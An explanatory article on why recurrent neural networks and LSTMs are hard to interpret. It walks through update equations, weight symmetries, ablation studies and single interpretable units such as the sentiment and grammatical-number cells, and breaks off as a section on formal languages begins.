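# Why recurrent neural networks are hard to analyse, and how attempts to read their weights have fared

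## What a recurrent network computes and why its state is hard to read

A recurrent neural network (RNN) processes a sequence one item at a time, applying the same weights at every step to the new input and to its own previous state. This hidden state is a vector of numbers and is the network's only memory of earlier inputs. The weights are numbers set during training and fixed while the network runs. Engineers have used RNNs to recognise speech, predict the next word of a text, label words with their parts of speech and control robots. The transformer, a design that handles all positions of a sequence at once, has since displaced them in most language work. *Temporal Rank in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Dobson and Ragni, 2026) describes a resurgence of interest in RNNs, because a transformer's computation grows with the square of the sequence length and because theoretical work suggests that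 general RNNs are better at tracking a changing situation over inputs of unlimited length.

It is much easier to write down the arithmetic that an RNN performs than to say what that arithmetic accomplishes. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, calls networks with loops of this kind "difficult to reason about and to train". *Symbolic, Distributed and Distributional Representations for Natural Language Processing* (Ferrone and Zanzotto, 2017), a survey of how language systems turn words into vectors, goes much further and calls the function that an RNN learns "basically impossible to analyze or interpret in any way". The journal version (Ferrone and Zanzotto, 2020) kept the sentence unchanged.

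### The update rule, unrolled

Ferrone and Zanzotto write the rule that takes the network from one step to the next as

hₜ = σ(W[hₜ₋₁, xₜ] + b)

The input at step t is xₜ, a vector of n numbers that might represent a word. The hidden state from the previous step is hₜ₋₁, a vector of d numbers whose coordinates are called units. The square brackets stack the two vectors into one of length d + n. W is a matrix of weights with d rows and d + n columns, and the bias b is a vector of d more weights. The activation function σ acts on each coordinate separately. Common choices are the logistic function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1; tanh, which maps it into the range from −1 to 1; and ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. It sometimes helps to split W into U, the columns that multiply the old state, and V, the columns that multiply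 the input. The rule then becomes hₜ = σ(Uhₜ₋₁ + Vxₜ + b).

Starting from an initial state h₀, usually all zeros, three steps give

h₁ = σ(W[h₀, x₁] + b)

h₂ = σ(W[σ(W[h₀, x₁] + b), x₂] + b)

h₃ = σ(W[σ(W[σ(W[h₀, x₁] + b), x₂] + b), x₃] + b)

Writing out the repeated update like this, as one formula in all the inputs so far, is called unrolling. The last line contains the same W three times, each copy inside the next, and the formula for a thirty-word sentence would contain thirty nested copies. As Jurafsky and Martin point out, unrolling turns the loop into an ordinary feedforward network, in which information flows only forwards, except that all its layers share their weights. Applying the update repeatedly turns a sequence of any length into one vector of d numbers, which is why Ferrone and Zanzotto call an RNN a learned composition function.

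### One unit and two inputs

The smallest possible case already shows most of the trouble. Take a network with a single unit, a recurrent weight of 2, an input weight of 1 and no bias:

hₜ = tanh(2hₜ₋₁ + xₜ), with h₀ = 0

The network receives two inputs, each 1 or −1. The table gives the state after the second input, the sensitivity of that state to the state after the first, and the state that the same weights would produce without tanh.

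| Inputs (x₁, x₂) | h₂ with tanh | Sensitivity of h₂ to h₁ | h₂ without tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.987 | 0.05 | 3 |
| (−1, 1) | −0.480 | 1.54 | −1 |
| (1, −1) | 0.480 | 1.54 | 1 |
| (−1, −1) | −0.987 | 0.05 | −3 |

The last input is the same in the first two rows, but the states have opposite signs because the network retains information about the first input. The third column gives the sensitivity, which is the derivative of h₂ with respect to h₁ and equals 2(1 − h₂²) for this network. After (1, 1) the unit is on the flat upper end of the tanh curve, so a small change in h₁ barely changes h₂. After (−1, 1) it is on the steep part, and the same small change has about thirty times the effect, even though the weight is 2 in both cases. How strongly the past affects the present therefore can't be determined without knowing the inputs.

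The difficulty disappears without tanh. The states become h₂ = 2x₁ + x₂ and h₃ = 4x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃, so each input contributes a term that doesn't depend on the other inputs. The sensitivity of each state to the previous one is 2 for every sequence.

### What Ferrone and Zanzotto mean by interpretable

By their standard, a composed representation is interpretable if someone can recover the parts from it. Written language meets this standard, since "a cat swallows a mouse" still contains the word "cat", unaltered and in its place, but vectors may not meet it. The 2017 preprint distinguishes human-interpretable vectors, in which each coordinate has its own meaning, from merely decodable ones, which look obscure but which some procedure can turn back into symbols. The journal version assesses methods for combining vectors by how "concatenative" they are, that is, how close they come to setting the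 parts side by side without changing them.

One kind of vector composition does well on this test. An additive model combines two words with vectors u and v into Au + Bv, where the matrices A and B depend on the grammatical relation between the words. Applying this rule repeatedly to "cows eat animal extracts" gives a sum in which each word vector is multiplied by a matrix, or a product of matrices, that marks the word's place in the sentence. Suppose that multiplying each of these matrices by its own transpose (the matrix with rows and columns exchanged) gives roughly the identity, and multiplying it by the transpose of any other gives roughly zero. Then multiplying the sum by the transpose of the verb's matrix nearly eliminates the other terms and leaves about twice the vector for "eat", because the verb enters the sum once for each of its two grammatical relations. Ferrone and Zanzotto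 concede that matrices learned from data do not generally have this property, and that someone has to construct matrices that do.

On their account, RNNs fail the test for two reasons. The activation function is non-linear, so the composed vector is not a sum from which a matrix could pick out one term. Training also fits the composition function to a task, such as judging whether a review is favourable, without rewarding the ability to rebuild the input. They say the same of the LSTM, an RNN that controls its state with learned gates, and regard the usual talk of gates that remember and forget as a "psychological" gloss on the equations.

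The argument from non-linearity is weaker than it looks, because the four input sequences in the table above lead to four different values of h₂. A lookup table can therefore recover both inputs from that single number, with or without tanh. However, tanh does give some histories nearly equal states. If the network receives a −1 and then five 1s, its state is 0.9948; after six 1s it is 0.9950. The first input changes the state by only about 0.0002, a difference that a little noise or rounding would hide.

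The argument from training is better, though it supports a narrower conclusion than the one drawn from it. A network trained to report whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s could solve the task perfectly by keeping one bit and discarding everything else. Nobody could rebuild the string from its state, yet "the state flips at every 1" would be a complete account of what the network does. The words "in any way" cover both failing to recover the parts and failing to understand the function, which are different failures. The comparison is also uneven, because the additive model passes when somebody designs its matrices to be readable, whereas the RNN has to pass with the weights it learned in training.

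### Where the difficulty comes from

Several separate obstacles hide behind the general complaint, and they do not all yield to the same methods.

The state has a fixed size but depends on all earlier inputs. Dobson and Ragni quantify the resulting limit by collecting the derivatives of hₜ with respect to every past input in one matrix, with d rows and a column for each number the network has received. A matrix cannot have more independent columns than it has rows, so at most d independent changes to past inputs can show up in the state. If a 200-unit network receives 1,000 single-number inputs, at least 800 independent small changes to those inputs will leave its state unchanged, to a first approximation.

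In practice the limit seems to be even tighter. Dobson and Ragni ran 200-unit networks for 100 steps and measured the stable rank of the matrix, a count of the directions that carry appreciable weight. In untrained networks of the standard kind, it levelled off early and stayed well below 200. The effects of inputs from different times tend to line up along the same few directions, which makes it hard to tell which part of a state is due to which input. Their evidence on trained networks is weaker, because they trained two conventional designs to add two marked numbers in a long list and neither learned to do it. We therefore can't learn much from these measurements about the states of networks that have succeeded at a task.

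An RNN also applies the same weights at every step, so an analyst cannot ask what the third step's weights are for, as they could with the third layer of a feedforward network. This complicates analysis even without an activation function. With a recurrent weight w, the one-unit network gives h₃ = w²x₁ + wx₂ + x₃, so raising w by 10 per cent raises the influence of the first input by 21 per cent and that of the second by 10 per cent, and leaves that of the third unchanged. With an activation function, the influence of an early input passes through a chain of multiplications, one per step, each involving the same matrix U and the slope of σ at that step. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) derives the best-known problem in training RNNs from this repeated multiplication: the influence of distant inputs tends to shrink, or sometimes grow, exponentially with the length of the sequence. The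 same chain means that a weight in U has no single effect that an analyst could look up.

The way the vector stores information also makes it hard to read. In what Ferrone and Zanzotto call a distributed representation, many units share each piece of information, and each unit helps represent many things. Their toy example encodes a word with only three numbers, its counts of vowels, consonants and other characters. This makes "mouse" more like "cat" than like "a", but "eats" and "some" get the same vector, and no single coordinate stands for any word. The coordinates in this example can be explained because a person chose them, whereas an RNN's are learned in training, and a unit may respond to a mixture of features that nobody has named.

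Training also makes recurrent networks hard to analyse. A network that translates and one that steers a robot arm use the same update rule and differ only in their weights, which depend on the training data, so inspecting the architecture explains very little about what either network does. The task doesn't determine the weights either. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) note in *Robot Fleet Learning via Policy Merging* that networks trained separately on the same data can behave alike with very different weights.

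### Different weights, identical behaviour

Some of those differences don't affect what the network computes, because the order of the units is arbitrary. Swapping two units, along with their rows and columns in U, their rows in V, their biases and their connections to the output, leaves the network's outputs unchanged. Wang and colleagues prove this for RNNs by induction over time. If the state at one step is a reordered copy of the original network's state, the next state is too, because σ acts on every coordinate in the same way. A layer of d units has d! equivalent orderings, which is 3,628,800 for ten units. Wang and colleagues encountered this problem when they tried to combine the skills of several robots by averaging the weights of their networks. Plain averaging easily fails because unit 5 in one network may have the same role as unit 40 in another.

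A ReLU unit can also be rescaled without changing the network's behaviour, by multiplying its bias and its incoming weights from the input and other units by a positive number, and dividing its outgoing weights to other units and the output by the same number. The size of a single weight is therefore partly arbitrary. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes that this rescaling does not work for activation functions such as tanh and the logistic function. Even for ReLU, the rescaling may not matter much. Wang and colleagues argue that training tends to keep weights small, and they prove that if no bias is zero, the version of a network with the smallest weights overall is unique apart from the order of its units.

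Tanh units also have a sign symmetry. The network hₜ = tanh(2hₜ₋₁ − xₜ) passes through the same states as the one-unit example but with opposite signs, so it produces the same output if that output reads −h instead of h. In larger networks, flipping the sign of one unit reverses the sign of every weight between it and the other units. The sign of a single connection therefore does not, by itself, indicate what the network computes.

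In *Uniqueness of Weights for Recurrent Nets*, Albertini and Sontag find that this freedom is quite limited for certain non-linear networks. The networks have no biases, and their activation function is odd, meaning that σ(−z) = −σ(z), as with tanh, and meets a technical independence condition. Any two starting states must also give different outputs for some input sequence, and no two units may have the same input weights up to sign. Two such networks give the same outputs for all input sequences only if reordering units and flipping signs turns one into the other. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to read weights, because complete knowledge of a network's behaviour would determine its weights almost entirely. The same is not true of a linear network, whose behaviour is unchanged by any invertible change of basis (the set of directions that serve as coordinates for the state). The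 non-linearity that Ferrone and Zanzotto say hides the inputs therefore also ties the weights to particular units.

But the theorem concerns every possible input sequence, and a task uses only some of them. In *Task-Restricted Symmetries in Recurrent Weight Space*, Dräger (2026) tested how much of U a trained tanh network could lose without performing worse. The test used ablation, which means removing or zeroing part of a network and seeing which behaviour suffers. Dräger first rewrote U in a rotated basis that separates what each direction of the state does by itself from the couplings between directions, then zeroed groups of couplings without retraining. In one 72-unit network that had learned to repeat a sequence, removing the couplings among the weaker directions left accuracy at 1.00. Removing those from the weaker directions into the dominant ones reduced accuracy to about 0.64, where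 guessing would give 0.5. In networks that generated sine waves, removing the couplings among the weaker directions raised the error from 0.004 to about 2.1, twice the error of a constant output at the average.

So a large block of weights can be unnecessary in one trained network and essential in another. Dräger also warns against concluding too much from the cases where ablation was harmless. The tasks were simple, and the network's activity may never have entered the relevant directions. If so, the ablation shows little about what those weights would do if it had.

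### Reading the state, the mechanism and the weights

People who say they understand an RNN can mean different things. The one-unit network is small enough to understand in all of these senses.

Reading the state means saying what information the hidden state holds. After two inputs, the sign of h₂ is the sign of the first input, and its size shows whether the second input agreed. For larger networks, researchers usually train a probe, a simple model that predicts some property, such as the tense of a sentence, from the network's internal values. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Dräger similarly points out that training a new decoder on a network damaged by ablation tests whether the information survives somewhere in the state, not whether the original network still works.

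Reading the mechanism requires more, namely a description of how the state changes that is good enough to predict behaviour on new inputs and under interventions. For the one-unit network, the description would be that an input of −1 makes the next state negative exactly when the current state is below 0.5. This predicts that after a long run of 1s, the state will stay positive through two inputs of −1 and turn negative at the third, which it does, going from 0.995 to 0.757, 0.474 and then −0.053. It also predicts that if an experimenter sets the state to 0.3, a single −1 will be enough to turn it negative. There would be no reason to expect a description that only summarised past observations to get this second prediction right.

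Reading the weights is the most demanding of the three. The analyst derives the mechanism from the trained numbers and says what each weight, or block of weights, contributes. The recurrent weight of 2 gives the unit its lasting memory. With no input, the update has two stable fixed points (states that it leaves unchanged), at about 0.96 and −0.96, and the unit stays near whichever one it has reached. A positive recurrent weight below 1 would let the state fade to zero. The input weight of 1 is large enough for inputs to switch the state's sign. If it were smaller than about 0.53, no run of −1s, however long, could turn the state negative once it had settled at the positive end.

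That derivation involved two weights and school calculus, but a 72-unit network like Dräger's has 5,184 weights in U alone. According to *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026), mathematical analysis has produced exact results about the dynamics of small networks but has had limited success explaining what large ones compute for a particular task. Early studies of language networks examined individual gates and other components. Later studies examined the state space, the set of all values the hidden state can take, and often found that trained networks use only a few of its dimensions.

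## Gates and single cells in LSTM language models

Most of those early studies examined the LSTM (long short-term memory), for years the standard recurrent design for language. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published it in 1997 to keep the influence of distant inputs from fading during training. Many of the LSTMs studied were language models, which learn from ordinary text to predict the next word or character. No one designed these networks to track quotation marks, sentiment or grammatical number, so any part that did so had learned to during training.

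### The equations and the usual story

An LSTM carries two vectors from one step to the next, a cell state c and an output h, each with d coordinates. Ferrone and Zanzotto write the update as

fₜ = σ(Wᶠ[hₜ₋₁, xₜ] + bᶠ)

iₜ = σ(Wⁱ[hₜ₋₁, xₜ] + bⁱ)

oₜ = σ(Wᵒ[hₜ₋₁, xₜ] + bᵒ)

c̃ₜ = tanh(Wᶜ[hₜ₋₁, xₜ] + bᶜ)

cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ c̃ₜ

hₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ)

The superscripts only label the four matrices and their biases. Here σ is the logistic function, so every coordinate of f, i and o lies between 0 and 1. The operation ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate.

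The vectors f, i and o are the gates. In the fifth line, each coordinate of the cell state (a cell, for short) keeps a fraction f of its old value and adds a fraction i of a candidate value c̃. In the last line, tanh squashes the new value and o scales the output that the rest of the network receives. The candidate line is the plain RNN update with its own matrix, so an LSTM amounts to an ordinary RNN that feeds a gated memory. It needs four matrices instead of one, so a layer with 650 cells and 650 inputs has about 3.4 million weights.

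LSTM gates are usually explained by their names. The forget gate f determines what the network erases, the input gate i what it writes and the output gate o what it outputs, and people then describe some weights as holding what the network must remember and others what it must forget. Ferrone and Zanzotto object that this account is "functional" and does not describe the content of the vectors. They are right about the content, because a forget gate value of 0.98 shows that the cell kept nearly everything it held, but not whether that was, for example, a noun's grammatical number or the distance to the end of a line.

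The story also blurs the difference between gates and weights. A gate value is computed for one step of one run, whereas the weights in Wᶠ stay fixed after training. In the 650-cell layer, each cell's row of Wᶠ contains 1,300 weights, which the layer uses together to compute that cell's forget gate from the current input and the whole previous output. No single weight represents something remembered or forgotten. Still, the functional account is exact within its limits, and some algebra extends it further than Ferrone and Zanzotto allow.

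### The cell as a weighted sum

The algebra comes from Lee, Levy and Zettlemoyer (2017), in *Recurrent Additive Networks*. It consists of unrolling the fifth line by itself. For one cell that starts at zero, three steps give

c₁ = i₁c̃₁

c₂ = f₂i₁c̃₁ + i₂c̃₂

c₃ = f₃f₂i₁c̃₁ + f₃i₂c̃₂ + i₃c̃₃

and after t steps

cₜ = a₁c̃₁ + a₂c̃₂ + … + aₜc̃ₜ, where aⱼ = iⱼ × fⱼ₊₁ × fⱼ₊₂ × … × fₜ

The LSTM's cell state is a sum with a separate term for each step, unlike the nested formula of the plain RNN. Each term is that step's candidate multiplied by its input gate and by every later forget gate. Suppose the input gates at three steps are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.7, and the forget gates at the second and third steps are 0.95 and 0.5. The three candidates then enter c₃ with coefficients of 0.43, 0.10 and 0.70.

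An LSTM cell's contents are multiplied by its forget gate at every step, so small differences between gates have large effects over time. A gate that stays at 0.9 for 20 steps keeps 12 per cent of what the cell held, and one that stays at 0.99 keeps 82 per cent. The first halves the cell's contents about every 7 steps and the second about every 69. To keep half of its value over 230 characters, a cell needs a forget gate that averages about 0.997.

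This sum resembles the additive models that Ferrone and Zanzotto consider readable, but its terms are candidates rather than inputs. Each candidate depends on the previous output, and therefore on everything the network has read up to that point. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this and designed a simpler network to avoid it. In their recurrent additive network, the candidate is just a matrix times the current input, and there is no output gate. The cell state is then a weighted sum of the transformed inputs.

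In four example sentences, they drew an arrow from each word to the earlier word with the largest coefficient in any cell. The arrows often linked verbs to their arguments, and nouns inside relative clauses to the noun that the clause describes. These links are suggestive, but the method leaves out the values that the coefficients multiply. A word whose coefficient is close to 1 contributes almost nothing if that value is close to zero.

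In the simpler network too, the gates depend on the previous output, so the coefficients are different for every sentence. An analyst can run the network, record the gates and work out each term. This gives an exact account of one run, which is more than a probe offers, but the analyst cannot read the terms off the trained matrices. The terms also do not show what would happen if a word were different. Suppose that in the three-step example another first word had led to a forget gate of 0.9 at the third step instead of 0.5. The coefficient of the second candidate would then have been 0.18 instead of 0.10, with no change to the second word.

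### Networks trained without some of their gates

Lee and colleagues' simpler network predicted text about as well as an LSTM. On a benchmark of a billion words, it had a third fewer recurrent weights than the LSTM and reached a perplexity of 47.9, or 47.2 without the final tanh, against the LSTM's 47.5. Perplexity measures a model's uncertainty about the next word, roughly as a number of equally likely candidates, so lower is better. The result cast doubt on whether the RNN inside the LSTM contributed much.

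Levy, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Long Short-Term Memory as a Dynamically Computed Element-wise Weighted Sum*, tested the idea on four language tasks by training LSTMs with parts left out. The table gives some of their results, measured by perplexity, the word overlap between predicted and correct answers to questions, the percentage of words a parser attached correctly and with the right grammatical label, and a standard score for English-to-German translation. Higher is better for all of these except perplexity.

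| Version of the network | Perplexity | Question answering | Parsing | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full LSTM | 83.9 | 78.2 | 88.05 | 38.19 |
| Candidate depends only on current input | 80.5 | 77.2 | 88.49 | 37.84 |
| The same, without output gate | 81.6 | 77.9 | 88.31 | 38.36 |
| Candidate and gates depend only on current input | 83.3 | 77.2 | 87.96 | 36.98 |
| No gates (plain RNN) | 140.9 | 66.5 | 84.61 | 26.52 |

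Without gates, the networks did far worse on every task. Cutting the candidate off from the previous state barely hurt performance, and even improved it in language modelling. The comparison favoured the full LSTM, since the experiments kept the training settings that earlier researchers had tuned for it. Levy and colleagues concluded that LSTMs succeed because of the weighted sum, not the RNN that feeds it.

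The fourth row is the most interesting for reading weights because, if the gates depend only on the current input, the catch described above disappears, at least in the first layer. An analyst could work out from the matrices alone what fraction of each cell every word in the vocabulary erases and how much it adds. For a vocabulary of 10,000 words and 650 cells, that means 6.5 million numbers for each gate, which would still need explaining but would not depend on unseen history. Mamba and other recent models also update their state linearly. In 2018 this simplification made a negligible difference to the language model in the table, but it raised the perplexity of a larger one from 78.8 to 82.9.

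Levy and colleagues trained each version from scratch, so their results show that a network can learn these tasks without feeding its state back into the candidate. But a normal LSTM, which has this connection during training, may well come to rely on it. To find out, one would have to damage the trained network, as Dräger did with tanh networks.

The same reservation applies to an earlier and much larger study of gates. In *LSTM: A Search Space Odyssey*, Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015) compared the standard LSTM with eight variants that each differed from it in one way. The tasks were labelling speech sounds, transcribing handwriting from pen movements and predicting the next notes in Bach chorales. They tried 200 random combinations of training settings for each version on each task, a total of 5,400 runs and about 15 years of processor time. They based their main conclusions on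 the best tenth of the runs.

Fixing the forget gate at 1, so that no cell ever loses anything, significantly hurt performance on all three tasks, as did removing the tanh from the last line. Removing the input gate or the output gate hurt performance on speech and handwriting but had no significant effect on music. Greff and colleagues guessed that language modelling would behave like music, and the table's results for models without an output gate fit that guess.

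One variant replaced the independent forget gate with f = 1 − i, so a cell forgot exactly as much as it took in. It did about as well as the standard design on every task. The GRU, a simpler and widely used gated network, couples forgetting and writing in the same way. Remembering and writing therefore don't need separate weights, although the usual account treats them as separate functions.

Greff and colleagues never tested an LSTM with only the forget gate. *The unreasonable effectiveness of the forget gate* (2018) tested that design and found that the initial values of the biases were crucial to making it work across a wide range of datasets. A gate may therefore look indispensable in one experiment but not in another simply because the remaining parts were trained better in the second.

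### Cells that track quotation marks and line length

Gate studies do not address Ferrone and Zanzotto's complaint about content. To address it, researchers looked at individual cells. This is a sensible approach in an LSTM because each forget gate multiplies only one cell, so a cell can hold a value for many steps without mixing it with its neighbours' values.

It is easy to design a useful cell by hand, as Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015) point out in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*. Let q be 1 when the current character is a quotation mark and 0 otherwise, fix the output gate at 1, and set

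f = σ(10 − 20q), i = σ(−10 + 20q), c̃ = tanh(−5hₜ₋₁)

At an ordinary character, f is 0.99995 and i is 0.00005, so the cell barely changes. At a quotation mark, the two values swap and the candidate, which has the opposite sign, replaces the old value. A cell that starts at −1 jumps to about 1 at the opening mark, is still at 0.98 after 230 ordinary characters, and returns to about −1 at the closing mark. Each weight in this cell has an obvious purpose. In 2015, it was still unknown whether training on real text would produce anything similar.

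Karpathy and colleagues trained character-level models on *War and Peace* and on the Linux source code. Their single-layer LSTMs had between 64 and 512 cells, or roughly 50,000 to 1.3 million weights, and they also trained deeper networks. They then coloured passages of text by the value of one cell at a time. One cell was high inside quotation marks and low outside them. Another started high at the beginning of each line and fell with every character until the line ended, in effect measuring line length. Others responded to comments in the code, to the condition after an "if", or to how deeply a block was indented.

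The quotation cell kept track of a quotation of about 230 characters, although training never passed error signals back over more than 100. This is good evidence that it had learned something more general than a set of memorised passages. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that it learned first from shorter quotations and then generalised to longer ones. Karpathy estimated that only about 5 per cent of cells had learned something recognisable, while a large share did nothing he could interpret.

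The coloured passages are a reading of the state. They show that one cell held information about quotations, but not whether the network used it. Karpathy and colleagues also compared their LSTM with a model limited to the previous 20 characters, and the LSTM was better at predicting special characters that depend on distant context. We would expect this if the cells were in use, but it doesn't connect any particular cell to any particular prediction. The coloured passages also didn't explain where the cell's behaviour came from. In an upper layer with 512 cells, each cell has 4,096 incoming weights, compared with a handful in the designed example.

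Karpathy and colleagues also measured how often each gate was nearly open (above 0.9) or nearly closed (below 0.1). Some forget gates were nearly open almost all the time, so their cells accumulated information over long stretches. No forget gate was nearly closed all the time. In the first layer, the gates mostly took intermediate values. They found this pattern in all their models and could not explain it. The threshold of 0.9 is loose, however. Over 20 steps, a gate at 0.91 keeps 15 per cent of a cell's contents and a gate at 0.999 keeps 98 per cent, yet both count as nearly open.

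*Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process hierarchical structure* (2017) applied the same measurements to a GRU. A few of its cells kept their contents much of the time, and several often did not use the previous state. According to the paper, such results are hard to interpret and can only hint at a cell's role.

### A unit for sentiment

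Two years later, researchers found a cell in a much larger network and could test it by changing its value. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a variant of the LSTM with 4,096 units to predict the next byte in 82 million Amazon product reviews. The network had roughly as many weights as there were reviews, and training took about a month on four graphics processors.

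They found the sentiment unit while testing whether the network's final state was useful for classifying text. They trained a linear classifier on all 4,096 values in that state, with a penalty that pushed most of the classifier's weights towards zero. The classifier needed surprisingly few labelled examples, and one of the values it relied on stood out. After the network had read a film review, this unit's value usually fell clearly into one of two ranges, depending on whether the review was favourable.

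A simple threshold on that unit classified 92.30 per cent of film reviews correctly, and a classifier with access to all 4,096 units managed 92.88 per cent. These figures suggest that the other units added little once the sentiment unit was available. Radford and colleagues infer that the network stored almost all its information about sentiment in that one unit, but the others might still have carried much of the same information. Testing this would require training a classifier without the sentiment unit.

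Radford and colleagues also fixed the unit at 1 or −1 while the network generated reviews. At 1 the output consisted of recommendations and comments from delighted customers, and at −1 it was mostly complaints. Some of the negative reviews also contained cheerful sentences, so the unit did not fully control sentiment. The experiment was still more telling than coloured text, because it showed that the network's predictions depended on this unit.

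The network also seemed to capture only part of what "sentiment" normally covers. On Yelp reviews of businesses, accuracy with all the units levelled off after a handful of labelled examples and improved by little more than one percentage point as the training set grew ten-thousandfold. Radford and colleagues suspected that the network, trained on product reviews, was insensitive to qualities such as hospitality and atmosphere, and thought that it relied mainly on the last few sentences of a long document. The unit may therefore have tracked the tone of recent text in a product review, which often but not always matches the writer's opinion.

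This answers part of Ferrone and Zanzotto's objection, since one coordinate of the state had a meaning that a person could name and check. The composition function is still unexplained, however. We know that the unit's value falls after "a waste of time and money", but not how some 80 million weights compute that change from the bytes.

### Two units for grammatical number

The most thorough of these single-cell studies, *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2019), examines how a network keeps track of whether a subject is singular or plural when another noun comes before the verb. In "the boys near the car greet the guy", for example, the verb has to agree with "boys" even though "car" is closer. The researchers used an existing language model with two layers of 650 units each, trained on Wikipedia. They tested it on artificial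 sentences of several fixed patterns, with 600 sentences for each combination of singular and plural. The network's answer counted as correct if it gave the right verb form a higher probability than the wrong one.

They then set the units to zero one at a time and repeated the tests. Two units in the second layer, 776 and 988, stood out. In the table, a dash marks a loss of less than 10 per cent.

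| Test sentences | Intact network | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb directly after subject | 100 | – | – |
| Plural subject, two adverbs before verb | 99.3 | 79.2 | – |
| Singular subject, two adverbs before verb | 98.7 | – | 82 |
| Plural subject, singular noun before verb | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| Singular subject, plural noun before verb | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| Sentences from real text | 93.9 | 75.3 | – |

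Without unit 776, the network did about as well as guessing when the subject was plural and a singular noun intervened, but it coped with singular subjects. Without unit 988, it coped with plural subjects but was reduced to guessing when the subject was singular and a plural noun intervened. Removing any other single unit did not consistently reduce accuracy to chance in these hard cases. The intact network was somewhat better at carrying plural subjects past a singular noun than the reverse. Lakretz and colleagues suggest that it defaulted to the plural verb form when uncertain, because that form is nearly always more common in English.

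The last row shows that removing the singular unit made little difference on the sentences from real text. An analyst who had used only those sentences would have missed the unit.

Lakretz and colleagues next compared the gates of the two units with the behaviour expected of a cell that reliably stores number. Such a cell should clear its old contents at the subject, open its input gate to store the number, then close the input gate and keep the forget gate near 1 until the verb. Both units followed this scheme closely, except that the input gate stayed slightly open for one word after the subject. Lakretz and colleagues speculate that this helps with compound nouns, where the second noun determines the number. The analysis made the remember-and-forget account specific by showing that the network stored whether the subject was singular or plural, in an identified cell, from the subject to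 the verb.

The outgoing weights were consistent with the same account. Unit 988 stored a singular subject as a value below −1, and its weights to singular verb forms were negative, so the stored value raised the probability of those forms. In both number units, the weights to singular verbs were clearly separated from the weights to plural verbs, while two arbitrarily chosen units showed no such separation. Only the match between the sign of the weight and the sign of the stored value matters, because an LSTM cell has the same sign symmetry as a tanh unit. In this small case, the trained weights can be read to explain why the stored value favours one verb form over another.

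The incoming weights are harder to read. Each unit has 5,200 of them, and together they must make a gate open at a subject but not at the next noun. Part of the explanation seems to be another unit, number 1150, which Lakretz and colleagues found in a separate search for units that track sentence structure. Its value indicated whether the sentence was still inside a phrase separating the subject from its verb, and it had strong connections to the two number units. The researchers conclude that the network relied to some extent on genuine syntax. The connections support this, but a large weight alone doesn't show how much a gate depends on it in a given sentence.

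Other units besides 776 and 988 also encoded number, but only over short distances. Lakretz and colleagues looked for them because ablating any single unit did not harm performance on the easiest sentences. They trained a probe on all units except 776 and 988 to recognise the subject's number when the subject appeared, then applied it to later words. The probe worked well until the next noun and then became systematically wrong, because these units encoded the number of the latest noun, whether or not it was the subject. Ten second-layer units with this short memory had outgoing weights that separated singular from plural verbs, as did the two long-range units.

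Lakretz and colleagues replicated the main findings with differently initialised copies of the network and with different training settings, so the two units are unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

### Units without a tidy label

Anyone who looks through hundreds of cells will find some that seem to match a familiar idea. Sellam, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *DeepBase*, illustrate the danger with an LSTM of 500 units that completed database queries one character at a time, predicting the next character with 80 per cent accuracy. In a plot of four units, one seemed to dip at every space, another did the reverse, and a third was active in the words "FROM" and "table". Sellam and colleagues call these observations guesses based on one short string. Their software lets a user write such a hypothesis as a function and scores every unit against it over a whole test set. This guards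 against reading too much into a few examples, but a high score still shows only a correlation.

Ming, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks*, doubted that single units were the right thing to label. They measured a unit's response to a word as the average change in the unit's value when the network read that word, across all its contexts. Each word generally changed almost every unit, and each unit could respond strongly to a whole set of words. In an LSTM with 600 cells per layer, "he" and "she" produced similar patterns of change across the cells, while "for" produced a very different one. In a smaller network, cells 48 and 123 both responded to verbs such as "buy" and "sell", but with opposite signs. Ming and colleagues therefore grouped units and words into clusters, and found some clusters dominated by prepositions or by verbs like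 "would" and "could".

This contradicts the number units less than it first appears to. A logistic gate is never exactly 0 or 1, so nearly every cell changes at least a little at every step, whatever it stores. The quotation cell designed by hand above also changes at each ordinary character, by less than one part in ten thousand. A cell can respond slightly to every word and still hold one piece of information reliably. The size of the changes matters more than their number, and on this measure Ming and colleagues found that an LSTM's responses were much sparser than those of a plain RNN. Their results do rule out labelling most cells in such a network with a single function each.

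A clear label is also a poor guide to a unit's importance. The ten short-memory units in Lakretz and colleagues' network are easy to label, because their outgoing weights separate singular from plural verbs. But removing any one of them did not impair agreement in the easiest sentences, presumably because the others could make up for it. The order of discovery also matters. Lakretz and colleagues first found two units that the network needed and then worked out what they stored. Karpathy and colleagues started from cells with a recognisable pattern, which does not guarantee that removing such a cell would change any prediction.

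Later work has continued to support the findings about number units. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) returned to these units and kept the 2019 account, in which units that track sentence structure signal when the number units should store and release their information. But researchers no longer expected that single units would usually carry meaning. Later studies of sentiment, for example, looked for it in directions across the whole state.

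## Small networks that recognise formal languages, and the automata extracted from them

A formal language is a set of strings over a fixed alphabet, defined by an exact rule. A network recognises the language if its output separates the strings that belong to it from those that don't. Researchers have trained RNNs on such languages since around 1990. They know the rule in advance, so they can compare what they find inside the network with a correct answer. This is harder with sentiment or grammatical number, because nobody can write down exactly what a network should compute to track them.

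### Parity and its two states

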